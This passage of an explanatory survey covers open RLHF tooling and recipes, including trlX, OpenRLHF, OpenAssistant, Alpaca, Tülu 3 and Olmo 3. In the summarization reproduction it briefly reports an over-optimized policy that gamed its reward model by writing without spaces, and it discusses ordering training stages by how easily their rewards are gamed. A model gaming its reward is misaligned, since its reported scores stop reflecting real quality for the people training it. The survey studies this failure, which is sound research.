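Many open groups chose methods such as DPO that train on answers collected beforehand. Hou and colleagues say these methods are popular because they are simple and stable, and describe PPO as resource-intensive and harder to train.

### trlX

CarperAI, an open-source group, built trlX to make RLHF possible for models with 70B or more parameters. Castricato (2023), a former team lead, calls CarperAI the largest open-source RLHF group in a one-page summary titled *trlX*. The full paper, *trlX* by Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023), describes separate setups for one GPU, several GPUs and several machines. The largest setup splits a single model across machines.

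Two techniques save most of the memory. The "Hydra" design freezes the lower layers of the policy. Those layers stay identical to the reference model's, so the program can store them once and duplicate only the upper layers. On a simple task of writing positive text, Havrilla and colleagues could freeze about half the layers without lowering the best reward. For larger models, freezing layers saved nearly 50% of the memory, also without lowering the reward. The second technique, low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), trained 0.03% as many parameters as full training on a 6.9B model and cut memory use to a third. Combining these techniques with DeepSpeed, a library that divides the stored data among GPUs, saved up to 75% of the memory on the 6B model GPT-J.

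To test trlX, Havrilla and colleagues repeated OpenAI's summarization work and Anthropic's helpfulness training, using public comparisons and a 6B reward model for each. Human judges compared each trained model with an SFT model of the same size. On summaries, the 6B and 20B PPO models won more than 70% of comparisons. On helpfulness, PPO models from 160M to 20B all won at least 60%. Havrilla and colleagues consider these rates comparable to the original ones, but OpenAI had compared its summaries with human-written ones. They therefore reproduced the finding that people prefer the output of models trained with RLHF, but not the original measurement. They also tested quality only up to 20B. For a 66B model, the paper reports only training speed, with half the layers frozen.

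The helpfulness models also provide evidence on the alignment tax. This table averages their accuracy over six tests of knowledge, common sense and text completion.

| Size | Base model | SFT | SFT, then PPO | PPO without SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 23.0% | 22.5% | 22.5% | – |
| 1.4B | 32.5% | 28.8% | 28.9% | – |
| 6.9B | 40.7% | 33.5% | 33.7% | 41.9% |
| 20B | 48.5% | 37.8% | 38.3% | 46.8% |

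SFT caused nearly all of the loss, and the loss grew with model size. This supports the idea that Anthropic's large models avoided a tax partly because they skipped SFT. Only the 6.9B and 20B models could skip it, because the smaller ones could not learn to raise their reward without it. The table probably understates the harm PPO can do, since PPO trained only eight layers and used a much lower learning rate. About two-thirds of the 20B model's loss came from two tests, including TriviaQA, where a chatty answer can lose marks even if it is right.

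PPO was sensitive to its settings. Havrilla and colleagues needed batches of at least 128 answers and had to scale the rewards by their recent spread. If they trained too long or set the KL penalty too low, the policy over-optimized. They also tried ILQL, an offline method that learns from stored answers labelled +1 or −1. It did slightly worse than PPO on summaries but used much less compute.

### Reproducing OpenAI's summarization results

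Huang and colleagues returned to the summarization task in March 2024 because summaries are short, quick to train on and fairly easy to judge. They wanted to reproduce Stiennon and colleagues' finding that results improve with model size.

Huang and colleagues started from three open Pythia models, with 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters. For each, they ran SFT on 116,722 Reddit posts with human-written summaries, trained a reward model on 92,858 of OpenAI's comparisons, and ran PPO on a million sampled summaries. They used the same learning rate throughout, whereas OpenAI had searched for a good one at each step. They ran everything with four random seeds, which set the chance elements of training such as the order of the data, and published the failed runs along with the successful ones.

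Larger models did better at every step. After SFT, their summaries shared more wording with the human-written ones. As reward models, they predicted people's choices more accurately. After PPO, GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to human-written ones more often, nearly 80% of the time for the best 6.9B model. The 2.8B and 6.9B models also beat OpenAI's released 1.3B model. Huang and colleagues do not report such a win for their 1B model, the closest in size, so the comparison doesn't show that their training was as good as OpenAI's at equal size.

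| Reward model | Agreement with people | Agreement with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 62.8% | about 40% |
| 2.8B | 66.9% | 72.6% |
| 6.9B | 68.9% | 76.7% |

The second column helps explain the worst failures. Two of the four 1B runs reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85. Both earned more reward than the other runs, even after subtracting the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. One of these policies had learned to write without spaces between words. If the team had run only one seed at this size, it might have seen only a failure or only a success.

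Using GPT-3.5 as the judge leaves some doubt about the win rates. PPO made the summaries longer, and longer summaries won more often, which could be because they covered more or because GPT-3.5 was biased toward longer summaries. When the researchers compared summaries of similar length, PPO still beat SFT at every length. They also scaled the policy and the reward model together, so the improvement with size could have come from either.

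### How a small error ruins a run

Huang and colleagues list 25 details that they had to settle. Several look trivial, and getting them wrong often produces no error message.

A program that trains on many summaries at once pads the shorter ones with a special marker and leaves the padding out of the loss. Programmers often reuse the end-of-text marker as padding to save effort. The program then also leaves the real end-of-text marker out of the loss, so the model never learns to stop.

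A model that doesn't stop also can't be scored properly, because the reward model learns to score a summary only at the end-of-text marker. Its output at other tokens is meaningless. In one example, a 1B reward model gave a summary 0.65 at the marker but −1.83 two tokens earlier. A program that reads the wrong position would train the policy on noise. Huang and colleagues therefore gave every summary without an end marker a fixed score of −1, which also taught the policy to finish within the 53-token limit.

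Dropout, a common training technique that switches off random parts of a network, also interferes with PPO. Before the first update, the probability ratio that PPO clips should be exactly 1, but with dropout on, two passes through the same model give different probabilities. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.30 when the policy generated it and 0.37 on the next pass. The ratio is about 1.23, above PPO's usual limit of 1.2, so PPO stops reinforcing a good token even though the policy has not changed. Dropout makes the KL penalty unreliable for the same reason, and turning it off fixes both problems.

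The 2019 reproduction revealed a similar problem with temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. The program divides the model's raw token scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. If two tokens' scores differ by 1, at a temperature of 0.7 the model chooses the higher-scoring one 81% of the time. If the training code omits the division, it computes that probability as 73%. In an informal test, this error made the KL divergence rise too fast and the results deteriorate.

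### What later tools made cheaper

*TRL*, Hugging Face's library, began as a new version of the 2019 code and mainly makes it easier to get started. It runs on a single GPU with standard software. When *TRL v1.0* (2026) came out in March, the library had more than 75 training methods and 3 million downloads a month. Its stable methods include SFT, reward modelling, DPO and GRPO. PPO is still available, but the release announcement does not list it as stable.

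*OpenRLHF* reduced the time needed to train large models with PPO. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that generating answers took about 80% of PPO's training time for a 7B model. Older tools kept all four models on the same GPUs, which left little memory for generating many answers at once. OpenRLHF spreads the models over separate GPUs and generates the answers with vLLM, software for running language models quickly. The table compares how many minutes OpenRLHF and Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat take to train on 1,024 prompts.

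| Size | GPUs | DeepSpeed-Chat | OpenRLHF | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 16 | 14 | 8 | 1.8 times |
| 13B | 32 | 25 | 10 | 2.5 times |
| 34B | 32 | 61 | 25 | 2.4 times |
| 70B | 32 | 173 | 75 | 2.3 times |

At these speeds, a run as long as OpenAI's, with 256,000 answers, would take a 70B model about 10,000 GPU-hours instead of 23,000. OpenRLHF's developers ran the comparison themselves, although they tuned DeepSpeed-Chat and fixed some of its bugs first. They also list PPO for a 7B model on four consumer RTX 4090 graphics cards, and give settings for a 70B model on 16 data-centre GPUs that move some of the optimizer's data to ordinary computer memory. Hou and colleagues used OpenRLHF for experiments with models of up to 200B parameters.

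GPUs still sit idle when one long answer holds up the rest of a batch. *OPPO* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) started processing each answer with the reward model while the policy was still generating it, and carried slow answers over to the next step. This made PPO 1.8 to 2.8 times faster than TRL's version and left the final reward unchanged.

*Slime*, from the developers of the GLM models, goes further by letting answer writing and training run at the same time. This saves the most time on agent tasks, where an attempt can involve many steps and take far longer than another. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes slime's three parts: one trains the model, one writes and scores answers, and a data buffer passes material between them. *GLM-5* (2026) describes using slime for every kind of reinforcement learning in that model's post-training, and Chang and colleagues at Amazon adapted it for both SFT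 and reinforcement learning. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), a system built on slime's design, trained a 744B model on terminal tasks with 64 GPUs, at a median of 263 seconds per step.

The faster designs use one program to write answers and another to train on them, which brings back the kind of error that dropout caused. If the training program receives text instead of the original tokens, it may split a word differently and train on tokens that the policy never chose. Models that send each token to a few specialized "experts" can also choose different experts in the two programs, which changes the token's probability. Chang and colleagues pass the exact tokens to the training program and reuse the original choice of experts. Answers can also become outdated if the policy changes before they are used. Yan and colleagues found that training on answers from five steps earlier slowed learning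 and produced a worse model. Miles can discard answers older than a set age.

Two teams that use the same tool may still run different procedures. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026) traced the history of seven open training tools, including TRL, OpenRLHF and slime. TRL sets the KL penalty to zero by default, which makes sense when the reward comes from an automatic check but removes a safeguard when it comes from a learned model. A paper that names only the tool and the algorithm therefore leaves out settings that can change the result.

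New methods also rarely reach these tools. The seven include methods from only 37 of the 1,598 papers that proposed a general training method between January 2025 and June 2026. Publishing code did not appear to help, since 44% of papers in both groups had done so. Public reports of failed training runs are even rarer. Pan found only 48 among 7,075 discussion threads, so a team whose run collapses often has to find the cause on its own.

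## The first open chat assistants, built from volunteer data and imitation

Even with open training code, outsiders still lacked a strong base model and good answers and rankings to train it on. In 2022 and 2023, some groups asked volunteers to write and rank answers. Others trained their models on answers from OpenAI's models, which was much cheaper.

Researchers had practical reasons to want an alternative to OpenAI's products. Three months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI ended access to Codex, its programming model, with three days' notice. This made at least 100 research papers that had relied on Codex harder to reproduce, according to *Opening up ChatGPT* (Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse, 2023).

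### CarperAI's plan and StableVicuna

In 2022, a week after releasing trlX, CarperAI announced what it called the first attempt at an open model trained with RLHF. Its parent research collective, EleutherAI, would train the model with a startup called Multi. Scale AI and Humanloop would help collect the human feedback, and Hugging Face would host the result. The developers planned to make the model "chinchilla-optimal", balancing its size against the amount of training text to get the most from their compute.

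The closest thing CarperAI released was StableVicuna, a 13B assistant built with Stability AI and published in April 2023. StableVicuna went through SFT, reward modelling and PPO, but it used neither a new base model nor new human feedback. It started from Vicuna, which another group had made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on people's conversations with ChatGPT. Stability AI lists three existing data sets used to train the reward model, with 516,731 comparisons in total. Two-thirds came from Stanford Human Preferences, a collection of group preferences among answers to questions on topics from cooking to philosophy. Most of the rest came from Anthropic's crowdworkers. For SFT, the developers mixed conversations written by volunteers with about 490,000 examples generated by OpenAI's models.

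Meta let only approved researchers use LLaMA, and only for non-commercial work. CarperAI therefore published the difference between StableVicuna's parameters and LLaMA's, and users had to get LLaMA separately and add the two. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *StableVicuna* page, CarperAI published neither the training code nor a paper. In its model card, *StableVicuna-13B*, CarperAI said it had not studied how the fine-tuning affected toxicity. It also said that GPT-4 generated a large set of examples that Stability AI attributes to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

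StableVicuna showed that an outside group could run the whole RLHF procedure on a 13B chat model, though it still depended on Meta for the base model and on other people's data for the rest of the training.

### How volunteers wrote and ranked conversations

OpenAssistant tried to collect the missing human data. The project belonged to LAION, an association whose image data sets had helped make the image generator Stable Diffusion possible. The developer Andreas Köpf and the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher were the main people behind the project, according to heise online's *OpenAssistant*. They wanted an assistant that could run on a single high-end consumer GPU.

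*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 volunteers built "conversation trees". One volunteer writes a request, such as one for ideas on regaining enthusiasm for a career, and two others each write an answer as the assistant. Someone else replies to one of the answers with the user's next message, and so on. Each path from the first request down through the tree is a separate conversation. One published configuration set a target of nine messages per tree. Volunteers completed one step at a time, so the project lost little when somebody left.

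| What the volunteers produced | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages | 161,443 |
| Languages | 35 |
| Quality ratings | 461,292 |
| Conversation trees | 66,497 |
| Trees with only an opening request | 52,159 |
| Completed trees | 10,968 |

Models wrote 8,576 of the total messages. Volunteers liked writing opening requests so much that the organisers had to draw lots to decide which ones to continue, which left many trees unfinished. Good answers took longer to write, since volunteers often had to research the topic first.

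Several people ranked the answers to each message, following guidelines to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first and to ignore length. An answer that admitted ignorance should rank below a correct answer but above a wrong one. These rules addressed two known weaknesses of preference data: people tend to favor long answers and confidently stated errors.

The project then had to merge the rankings, and majorities can contradict each other. Suppose seven volunteers rank three lists of career advice. Three choose the order A, B, C, two choose B, C, A, and two choose C, A, B. List A beats B by five votes to two, B beats C by five to two, and C beats A by four to three. OpenAssistant used a voting method called ranked pairs, which accepts the largest majorities first and skips any that contradict those already accepted. Here it skips C over A and returns the order A, B, C. Merging rankings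 makes the data less dependent on one person's judgement than OpenAI's, where most comparisons were each judged by only one contractor. But the merged order doesn't show that four of the seven volunteers preferred C to A.

The larger group of contributors was still not representative. In an early survey of 226 contributors, 201 were men and 10 were women, and the median age was 26. The organisers recruited respondents through the project's chat server, so the survey may exaggerate the imbalance. A few very active contributors also produced a large share of the data, most of it in English and Spanish.

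Some volunteers pasted in answers from ChatGPT. The organisers banned those they caught and searched for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model", but Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge they could not remove every copied answer.

### What OpenAssistant's models could do

The first models, released on 15 April 2023, had gone through SFT only. Stanley (2023), a member of the team, described two versions. Anyone could use the one based on Pythia 12B, even commercially. The one based on LLaMA 30B was for research only and, like StableVicuna, was released as differences from LLaMA's parameters. The team also released a reward model and promised to release RLHF versions later.

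In an online study, people compared answers from OpenAssistant's 12B model with those from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. Excluding ties, OpenAssistant won 48.3% of 5,889 comparisons, give or take 1.3 points, so ChatGPT's lead was small but probably real. The result was impressive for a 12B model trained on volunteers' answers, but it doesn't show whether the volunteers' rankings were useful, because the model had learned only to imitate their answers.

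The final version of the paper, from October 2023, compares SFT models with RLHF models and finds uneven gains from reinforcement learning. A shortage of rankings may be one reason. Stability AI counted 7,213 preference samples in the OpenAssistant data it used, compared with 160,800 in Anthropic's. Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons just to do much better than chance.

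Kilcher announced the end of the project in a video on 24 October 2023. The team had partly met its goal, because other developers were using the data. But according to Willison in *OpenAssistant is Completed*, running the servers and the moderation took more effort than the team could justify. Some supporters were angry. In *The Biggest Problem with Open Assistant Right Now*, one of them, JuliaBonita, blamed poor leadership and "terrible communication". Someone who appeared to be on the team replied that the founders all had other obligations and that too few qualified volunteers wanted to take over. LAION published a final data set, oasst2, which remained available after the chat service ended.

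### Alpaca and training on another model's answers

Imitating an existing model takes far less organisation than collecting data from volunteers. In March 2023 a group at Stanford released Alpaca, which they made by fine-tuning LLaMA 7B on 52,000 examples written by text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, started with 175 requests and answers written by people. They showed some of these to OpenAI's model as examples, then had it invent new requests and answer them.

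Alpaca's training examples cost less than $500. The training took three hours on eight data-centre GPUs and cost less than $100. It used no rankings, reward model or reinforcement learning, but Alpaca still benefited indirectly from the human work behind OpenAI's model. Liesenfeld and colleagues call this dependence "parasitizing on the human labour encoded in source models".

Five of the Stanford researchers compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 in a blind test. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. With so few comparisons, its true win rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 58%. Each request was a single message, for tasks such as writing emails. Taori and colleagues also found that Alpaca seemed to invent facts more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

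The researchers closed the public demo on 21 March, about a week after launch, because of hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters". The demo had used OpenAI's moderation service to block harmful content and a watermark to make Alpaca's text detectable, but neither safeguard would apply to a copy that somebody else trained. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) reported that more than 2,400 people had copied the code by early April, and that a variant called Alpaca-LoRA could run on a Raspberry Pi, a $55 computer the size of a credit card.

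Commercial use was another matter. LLaMA's licence ruled it out, and OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' output to develop competing ones.

Other groups combined the same few ingredients in different ways:

| Assistant | Base model | Main source of its example answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | LLaMA 7B | text-davinci-003 | No |
| Vicuna | LLaMA | ChatGPT conversations that users had shared | No |
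| Koala | LLaMA 13B | ChatGPT conversations and Alpaca's data | No |
| Dolly | Pythia | 15,000 examples from the company Databricks | No |
| OpenAssistant, first release | Pythia 12B, LLaMA 30B | Volunteers | No |
| StableVicuna | Vicuna 13B | GPT-3.5 models and volunteers | PPO |

Vicuna's developers claimed that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Many people in the industry concluded that companies with private models would soon have no advantage. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of Alpaca's creators, disagreed, telling The Stanford Daily that much of Alpaca's performance came from LLaMA and that the base model was "still a key bottleneck".

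### What imitation copied and what it didn't

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley tested the claim that imitation had nearly closed the gap with proprietary models. They trained three base models to imitate ChatGPT: GPT-2 (1.5B parameters) and LLaMA (7B and 13B). They varied the amount of training text from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. Most of it came from conversations that users had posted online, and the rest from a research collection and public chat channels.

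About 70 crowdworkers then compared the imitation models with ChatGPT on 255 new requests, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But adding more imitation data soon stopped raising the ratings. On tests of general knowledge, programming and factual questions, the imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse.

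One of the requests was to explain how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm with no critic (value model). ChatGPT's mostly correct answer had an overview, a list of differences and a summary. The imitation model's answer had the same structure and sounded just as confident, but it included the false claim that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action. A crowdworker who did not know the subject would have had little reason to prefer ChatGPT's answer.

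Gudibande and colleagues measured how far the style had transferred by comparing each model's answers with ChatGPT's. They also compared two ChatGPT answers to the same request, which gives a rough upper limit on similarity.

| Similarity to ChatGPT | LLaMA before training | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
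| Includes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Correlation between answer lengths | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The models had fully learned the authoritative tone after 20 million tokens. Style is easy to learn because the same habits recur in thousands of answers, whereas a particular fact may appear in only one. Gudibande and colleagues argue that ChatGPT's wider knowledge came from pretraining, and that imitation data, with perhaps a thousandth as much text, could not replace that pretraining. In their view, fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has. It may even do harm when the examples contain facts the model never learned, because this trains the model to guess.

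The researchers also tried narrower imitation. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers resembling those in Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia. The table gives the scores of models with no imitation training, broad training on ChatGPT conversations, and this narrow training. ChatGPT scored 31.

| Imitation training | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
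| Broad | 10 | 15 |
| Narrow | 22 | 27 |

At 13B, the narrow training closed seven points of the 11-point gap between LLaMA and ChatGPT. Its 6,000 examples probably didn't teach the model many of the facts in the test. Answers counted only if they exactly matched a reference answer. Since the answers in the narrow examples were just a few words long, the model probably learned to give facts it already knew in the required form. Exact-match scoring may also explain part of the drop after broad training, which taught the models to write like a chat assistant. It can't explain everything, since broad training didn't improve scores on MMLU's multiple-choice questions either.

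These results make the earlier comparisons with OpenAI's models harder to interpret. Alpaca's 90 wins and OpenAssistant's 48.3% both came from people choosing between answers, which doesn't require them to notice a factual mistake. In the Berkeley study, GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as people's, so replacing the people with GPT-4 did not solve the problem. However, the study does not show how accurate OpenAssistant's models were, because OpenAssistant's data came mostly from people rather than ChatGPT.

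By imitating ChatGPT, the models did learn to decline some requests, and they produced less toxic text than the base models.

### What a larger base model changed

When trained on the same imitation data, larger base models scored higher on the knowledge and programming tests and got better ratings from GPT-4. Part of this trend reflects progress in pretraining rather than size, because GPT-2 dates from 2019 and LLaMA from 2023. The two LLaMA models allow a cleaner comparison of size. On Natural Questions, the 13B model scored three points higher than the 7B model before imitation and five points higher after broad imitation.

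Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should work on better base models instead of collecting more of ChatGPT's answers. They also concluded that if two groups have equally good base models, one can copy the behaviour of the other's assistant without paying for human examples, so a company whose only advantage is its fine-tuning data is easy to imitate.

The study is limited as evidence about imitation in general. The researchers tested models only up to 13B parameters and used ChatGPT only as a source of answers to copy. They noted that ChatGPT could also judge answers and supply feedback for reinforcement learning. Later open recipes used models both to write answers and to judge them, with stronger base models and much more data.

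### How open these assistants were

Many of these projects called themselves open source. In June 2023, Liesenfeld and colleagues graded 15 of them as open, partly open or closed on each of 13 features, including the code, the data and parameters at each stage of training, the licence and the documentation. All 15 were more open than ChatGPT, but at most half shared the data behind what the survey calls the RLHF stage. Few had a scientific paper, and none had a peer-reviewed one, although OpenAssistant's paper later appeared at NeurIPS, a peer-reviewed machine learning conference.

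Projects that built on LLaMA could not disclose its pretraining data, because Meta had not published it. Restrictions on use could also get lost as data passed between projects. The Technology Innovation Institute advertised its Falcon models as ready for commercial use, but their training included data from Baize, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT had held with itself. Baize's creators had prohibited commercial use.

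Even the figure of half overstates how many projects shared human preference data. According to a note on the survey's later online table, Opening up ChatGPT, the "RL" columns can refer to any fine-tuning that makes a model follow instructions. For StableVicuna, the table lists the examples used for SFT but omits the two largest preference data sets. It also labels one set of examples as human, although a GPT model wrote it.

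OpenAssistant and a set of multilingual models from the BigScience collaboration were the top two projects in the 2023 ranking. BigScience had fine-tuned its models on a collection of existing language tasks, without human preferences. The European Open Source AI Index's *Open Assistant* page lists public data, parameters and training code, but it describes an SFT version of the model. StableVicuna had gone through full RLHF, but its developers disclosed much less about its training.

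## Present open recipes and the access they give

By late 2024, open developers had much better base models than LLaMA to start from, but the companies behind the best assistants still published little about how they had trained them. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) noted in *Tülu 3* that none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers, had public post-training data. Tülu 3 was their attempt at a complete public recipe. Olmo 3 has since opened up pretraining as well, and Amazon's Rufus-Air has added stages for agents that use tools.

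### Tülu 3: a model as the judge

A team at the Allen Institute for AI started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with 8B, 70B and 405B parameters. They trained each with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and released the data, the code and the model from every stage.

SFT used about 939,000 prompts. People wrote some of them, including 100,000 from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and 7,132 from OpenAssistant's volunteers. The team left out the shared ChatGPT conversations used to train Vicuna because the users had not agreed to that use. To fill gaps, the team used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate about 220,000 mathematics problems and 35,000 programming problems. Each was written from the viewpoint of a made-up person, such as a machine learning researcher, which kept the problems varied.

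For DPO, four models from a large pool answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the chosen one, and a random lower-rated answer became the rejected one. Including answers from Tülu's own SFT model improved the results. Adding new prompts also helped, but making six times as many pairs from the same prompts did not. The choice of judge hardly mattered in a trial on 10,000 prompts, where the trained models averaged 57.3 with GPT-4o and 57.2 with Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download.

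The last stage used about 30,000 mathematics problems and precise instructions, such as "write exactly three paragraphs", with answers that a program could check. A correct answer earned a reward of 10 and anything else earned 0. The table gives average test scores after each stage, along with those of Meta's own assistants built on the same base models.

| Size | SFT | DPO | Verifiable rewards | Meta's assistant |
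|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 62.9 |
| 70B | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 74.1 |
| 405B | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 | 79.0 |

DPO added less at each larger size, although the 405B averages cover a slightly different set of tests and the larger models had less room to improve. Verifiable rewards had their largest effect at 405B, where they raised the MATH score to 67.3 in the last stage, after DPO had lowered it from 63.4 to 59.9. Small differences between finished models may mean little, because the average ranged from 70.0 to 72.6 when Lambert and colleagues repeated the 70B SFT run with other random seeds.

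Preference training mostly changed the models' chat behavior. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO raised the 8B model's score from 12.4 to 33.5. It also lowered the model's safety score from 93.1 to 87.2. That score counts both refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones.

The team also tried PPO with a learned reward model. With little tuning, it scored slightly below DPO and took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took four hours on one. They therefore used PPO only with verifiable rewards. Adding the reward model's score to those rewards made the results noisier.

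### Why a weak answer can teach a stronger model

Tülu 3 depended on strong models to write good answers and on GPT-4o to rate them, which cost about $10,000. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* whether preference training needs good answers or only a consistent difference between two answers.

One experiment isolates the effect by counting bold headings. Meta's assistant Llama 3.2 3B normally averaged 5.9 per answer, and the researchers trained it on answers with only two or three.

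| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, three headings preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two headings preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with three headings | 6.1 |

SFT trained the model to imitate its examples, so the target was three headings. DPO raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and the only consistent difference here was that the chosen answer had more headings. The data set no upper limit, and the model ended up turning almost every word into a heading. Training on such comparisons can push a model beyond both of the answers it learns from, which can make its output better or worse.

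Geng and colleagues proved a version of this for a simple classifier that answers yes or no depending on which side of a plane a point lies. Each model has its own plane, tilted away from the correct one. Its quality $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between them, and its accuracy is $1-\arccos(\alpha)/\pi$. Write $\alpha_0$ for the student, $\alpha_c$ for the teacher whose answers always win and $\alpha_r$ for the one whose answers always lose. A small step of preference training then improves the student if

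$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0 s>0$$

where $s$ measures how far the step repeats the student's own errors. In a model with many dimensions, $s$ is usually close to zero, because unrelated errors rarely point the same way. What remains is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other and the student is not yet perfect.

Suppose $\alpha_0=0.8$, $\alpha_c=0.5$ and $\alpha_r=0.3$. The student is right 79.5% of the time and the teachers 67% and 60%. With $s=0$ the expression equals 0.072, so the student improves. If the teachers' errors are unrelated, stopping training at the best point raises the student's accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, and further training lowers it. If both teachers err in the same direction, subtracting one from the other cancels most of the error, and the student can reach 88.5%. This may be one reason two models from the same family make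 a useful pair.

The method also worked on a real assistant. Geng and colleagues took the 8B Tülu 3 model after SFT and replaced the preference data with pairs of answers that no judge had evaluated. Qwen 2.5 3B, a small assistant from Alibaba, wrote every chosen answer, and the 1.5B version wrote every rejected one.

| Preference data for the 8B model | Average on 11 tests |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 57.2 |
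| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

The 3B Qwen model averages 57.5 on these tests, about the same as the student before training. The smaller model's answer was sometimes better, but GPT-4o's labels matched the ranking by model size 80.5% of the time, and using those labels instead did not raise the average.

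A larger difference in quality between the preferred and rejected answers helped until it reached about half a point on GPT-4o's five-point scale, after which the gains levelled off. But training the student to prefer the 72B Qwen model's answers to those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse, perhaps because it learned to avoid rejected answers that were better than its own. The student had already learned from human-written and GPT-4o answers during SFT, so the experiment removes strong supervision from only one stage of training.

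### Olmo 3: open from the first token

Tülu 3 builds on Llama, whose pretraining data Meta has not published, so a large part of the process remained closed. In November 2025 the Allen Institute released its own 7B and 32B base models, along with the roughly six trillion tokens of pretraining data, the code, the training logs and the intermediate checkpoints. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3* how they turned each base model into several assistants. The Think models reason at length before answering, and the Instruct models answer directly. Both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

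Delta learning supplies 125,000 of the 260,000 preference pairs for the 7B Instruct model. In each of these, the preferred answer comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about 50 times smaller. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 chose the preferred and rejected answers from those generated by a pool of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 pairs are multi-turn conversations.

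The final reasoning model, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, comes close to Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, whose developers released the parameters but not the training data.

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 57.5 | 67.3 |
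| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.4 | 88.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general requests) | 69.1 | 75.6 |

Olmo 3 leads on mathematics and instruction following, two of the skills its reinforcement learning targeted, and trails on knowledge and chat. Qwen3 was trained on about six times as many tokens as Olmo 3.

The institute also applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT, to give researchers a clean test case. Most research on verifiable rewards starts from models with undisclosed pretraining data, which may contain the test questions. Ettinger and colleagues point out that even a meaningless reward can appear to work as well as a real one in such a model. With Olmo 3, researchers can search the training data to rule out this contamination.

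### Rufus-Air: RLHF at the end

In September 2026 Chang and colleagues at Amazon published a recipe for a larger model, the 106B GLM-4.5-Air-Base. It begins with SFT on nine million examples from 17 public data sets. Reinforcement learning then covers reasoning, programming, instruction following, general tool use, coding agents and web search, in that order. RLHF is the eighth and last stage.

The stages mostly run from the reward that is hardest to game to the easiest, so RLHF comes last. Mathematics and code come early because a program checks the output, which also lets those stages run longer with less risk. A language model judges instruction following, but that stage also comes early because the model being trained was already fairly good at it and the judge left little to exploit. Chang and colleagues say that this order worked but did not show that it was the best.

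The RLHF stage was meant to fix two problems. Answers had grown longer during the earlier stages without becoming more useful, and none of those stages had checked the final answers for harmful or incoherent content. The team used GRPO with five answers per prompt and an open 8B reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. They reduced the reward for overlong answers only when the reward was positive, so a bad answer kept its low score.

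Finding suitable prompts was harder than choosing an algorithm. The team considered three public collections of human preferences. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 had the most varied tasks, but the reward model scored them unreliably, and training on them worsened scientific reasoning and instruction following. Anthropic's 2022 prompts also worsened performance at first, mostly in programming and instruction following. The team removed examples with missing or broken answers and trained on the remaining 75,815. These results agree with earlier findings from ByteDance and NVIDIA that a reward model is only useful on prompts it can score reliably.

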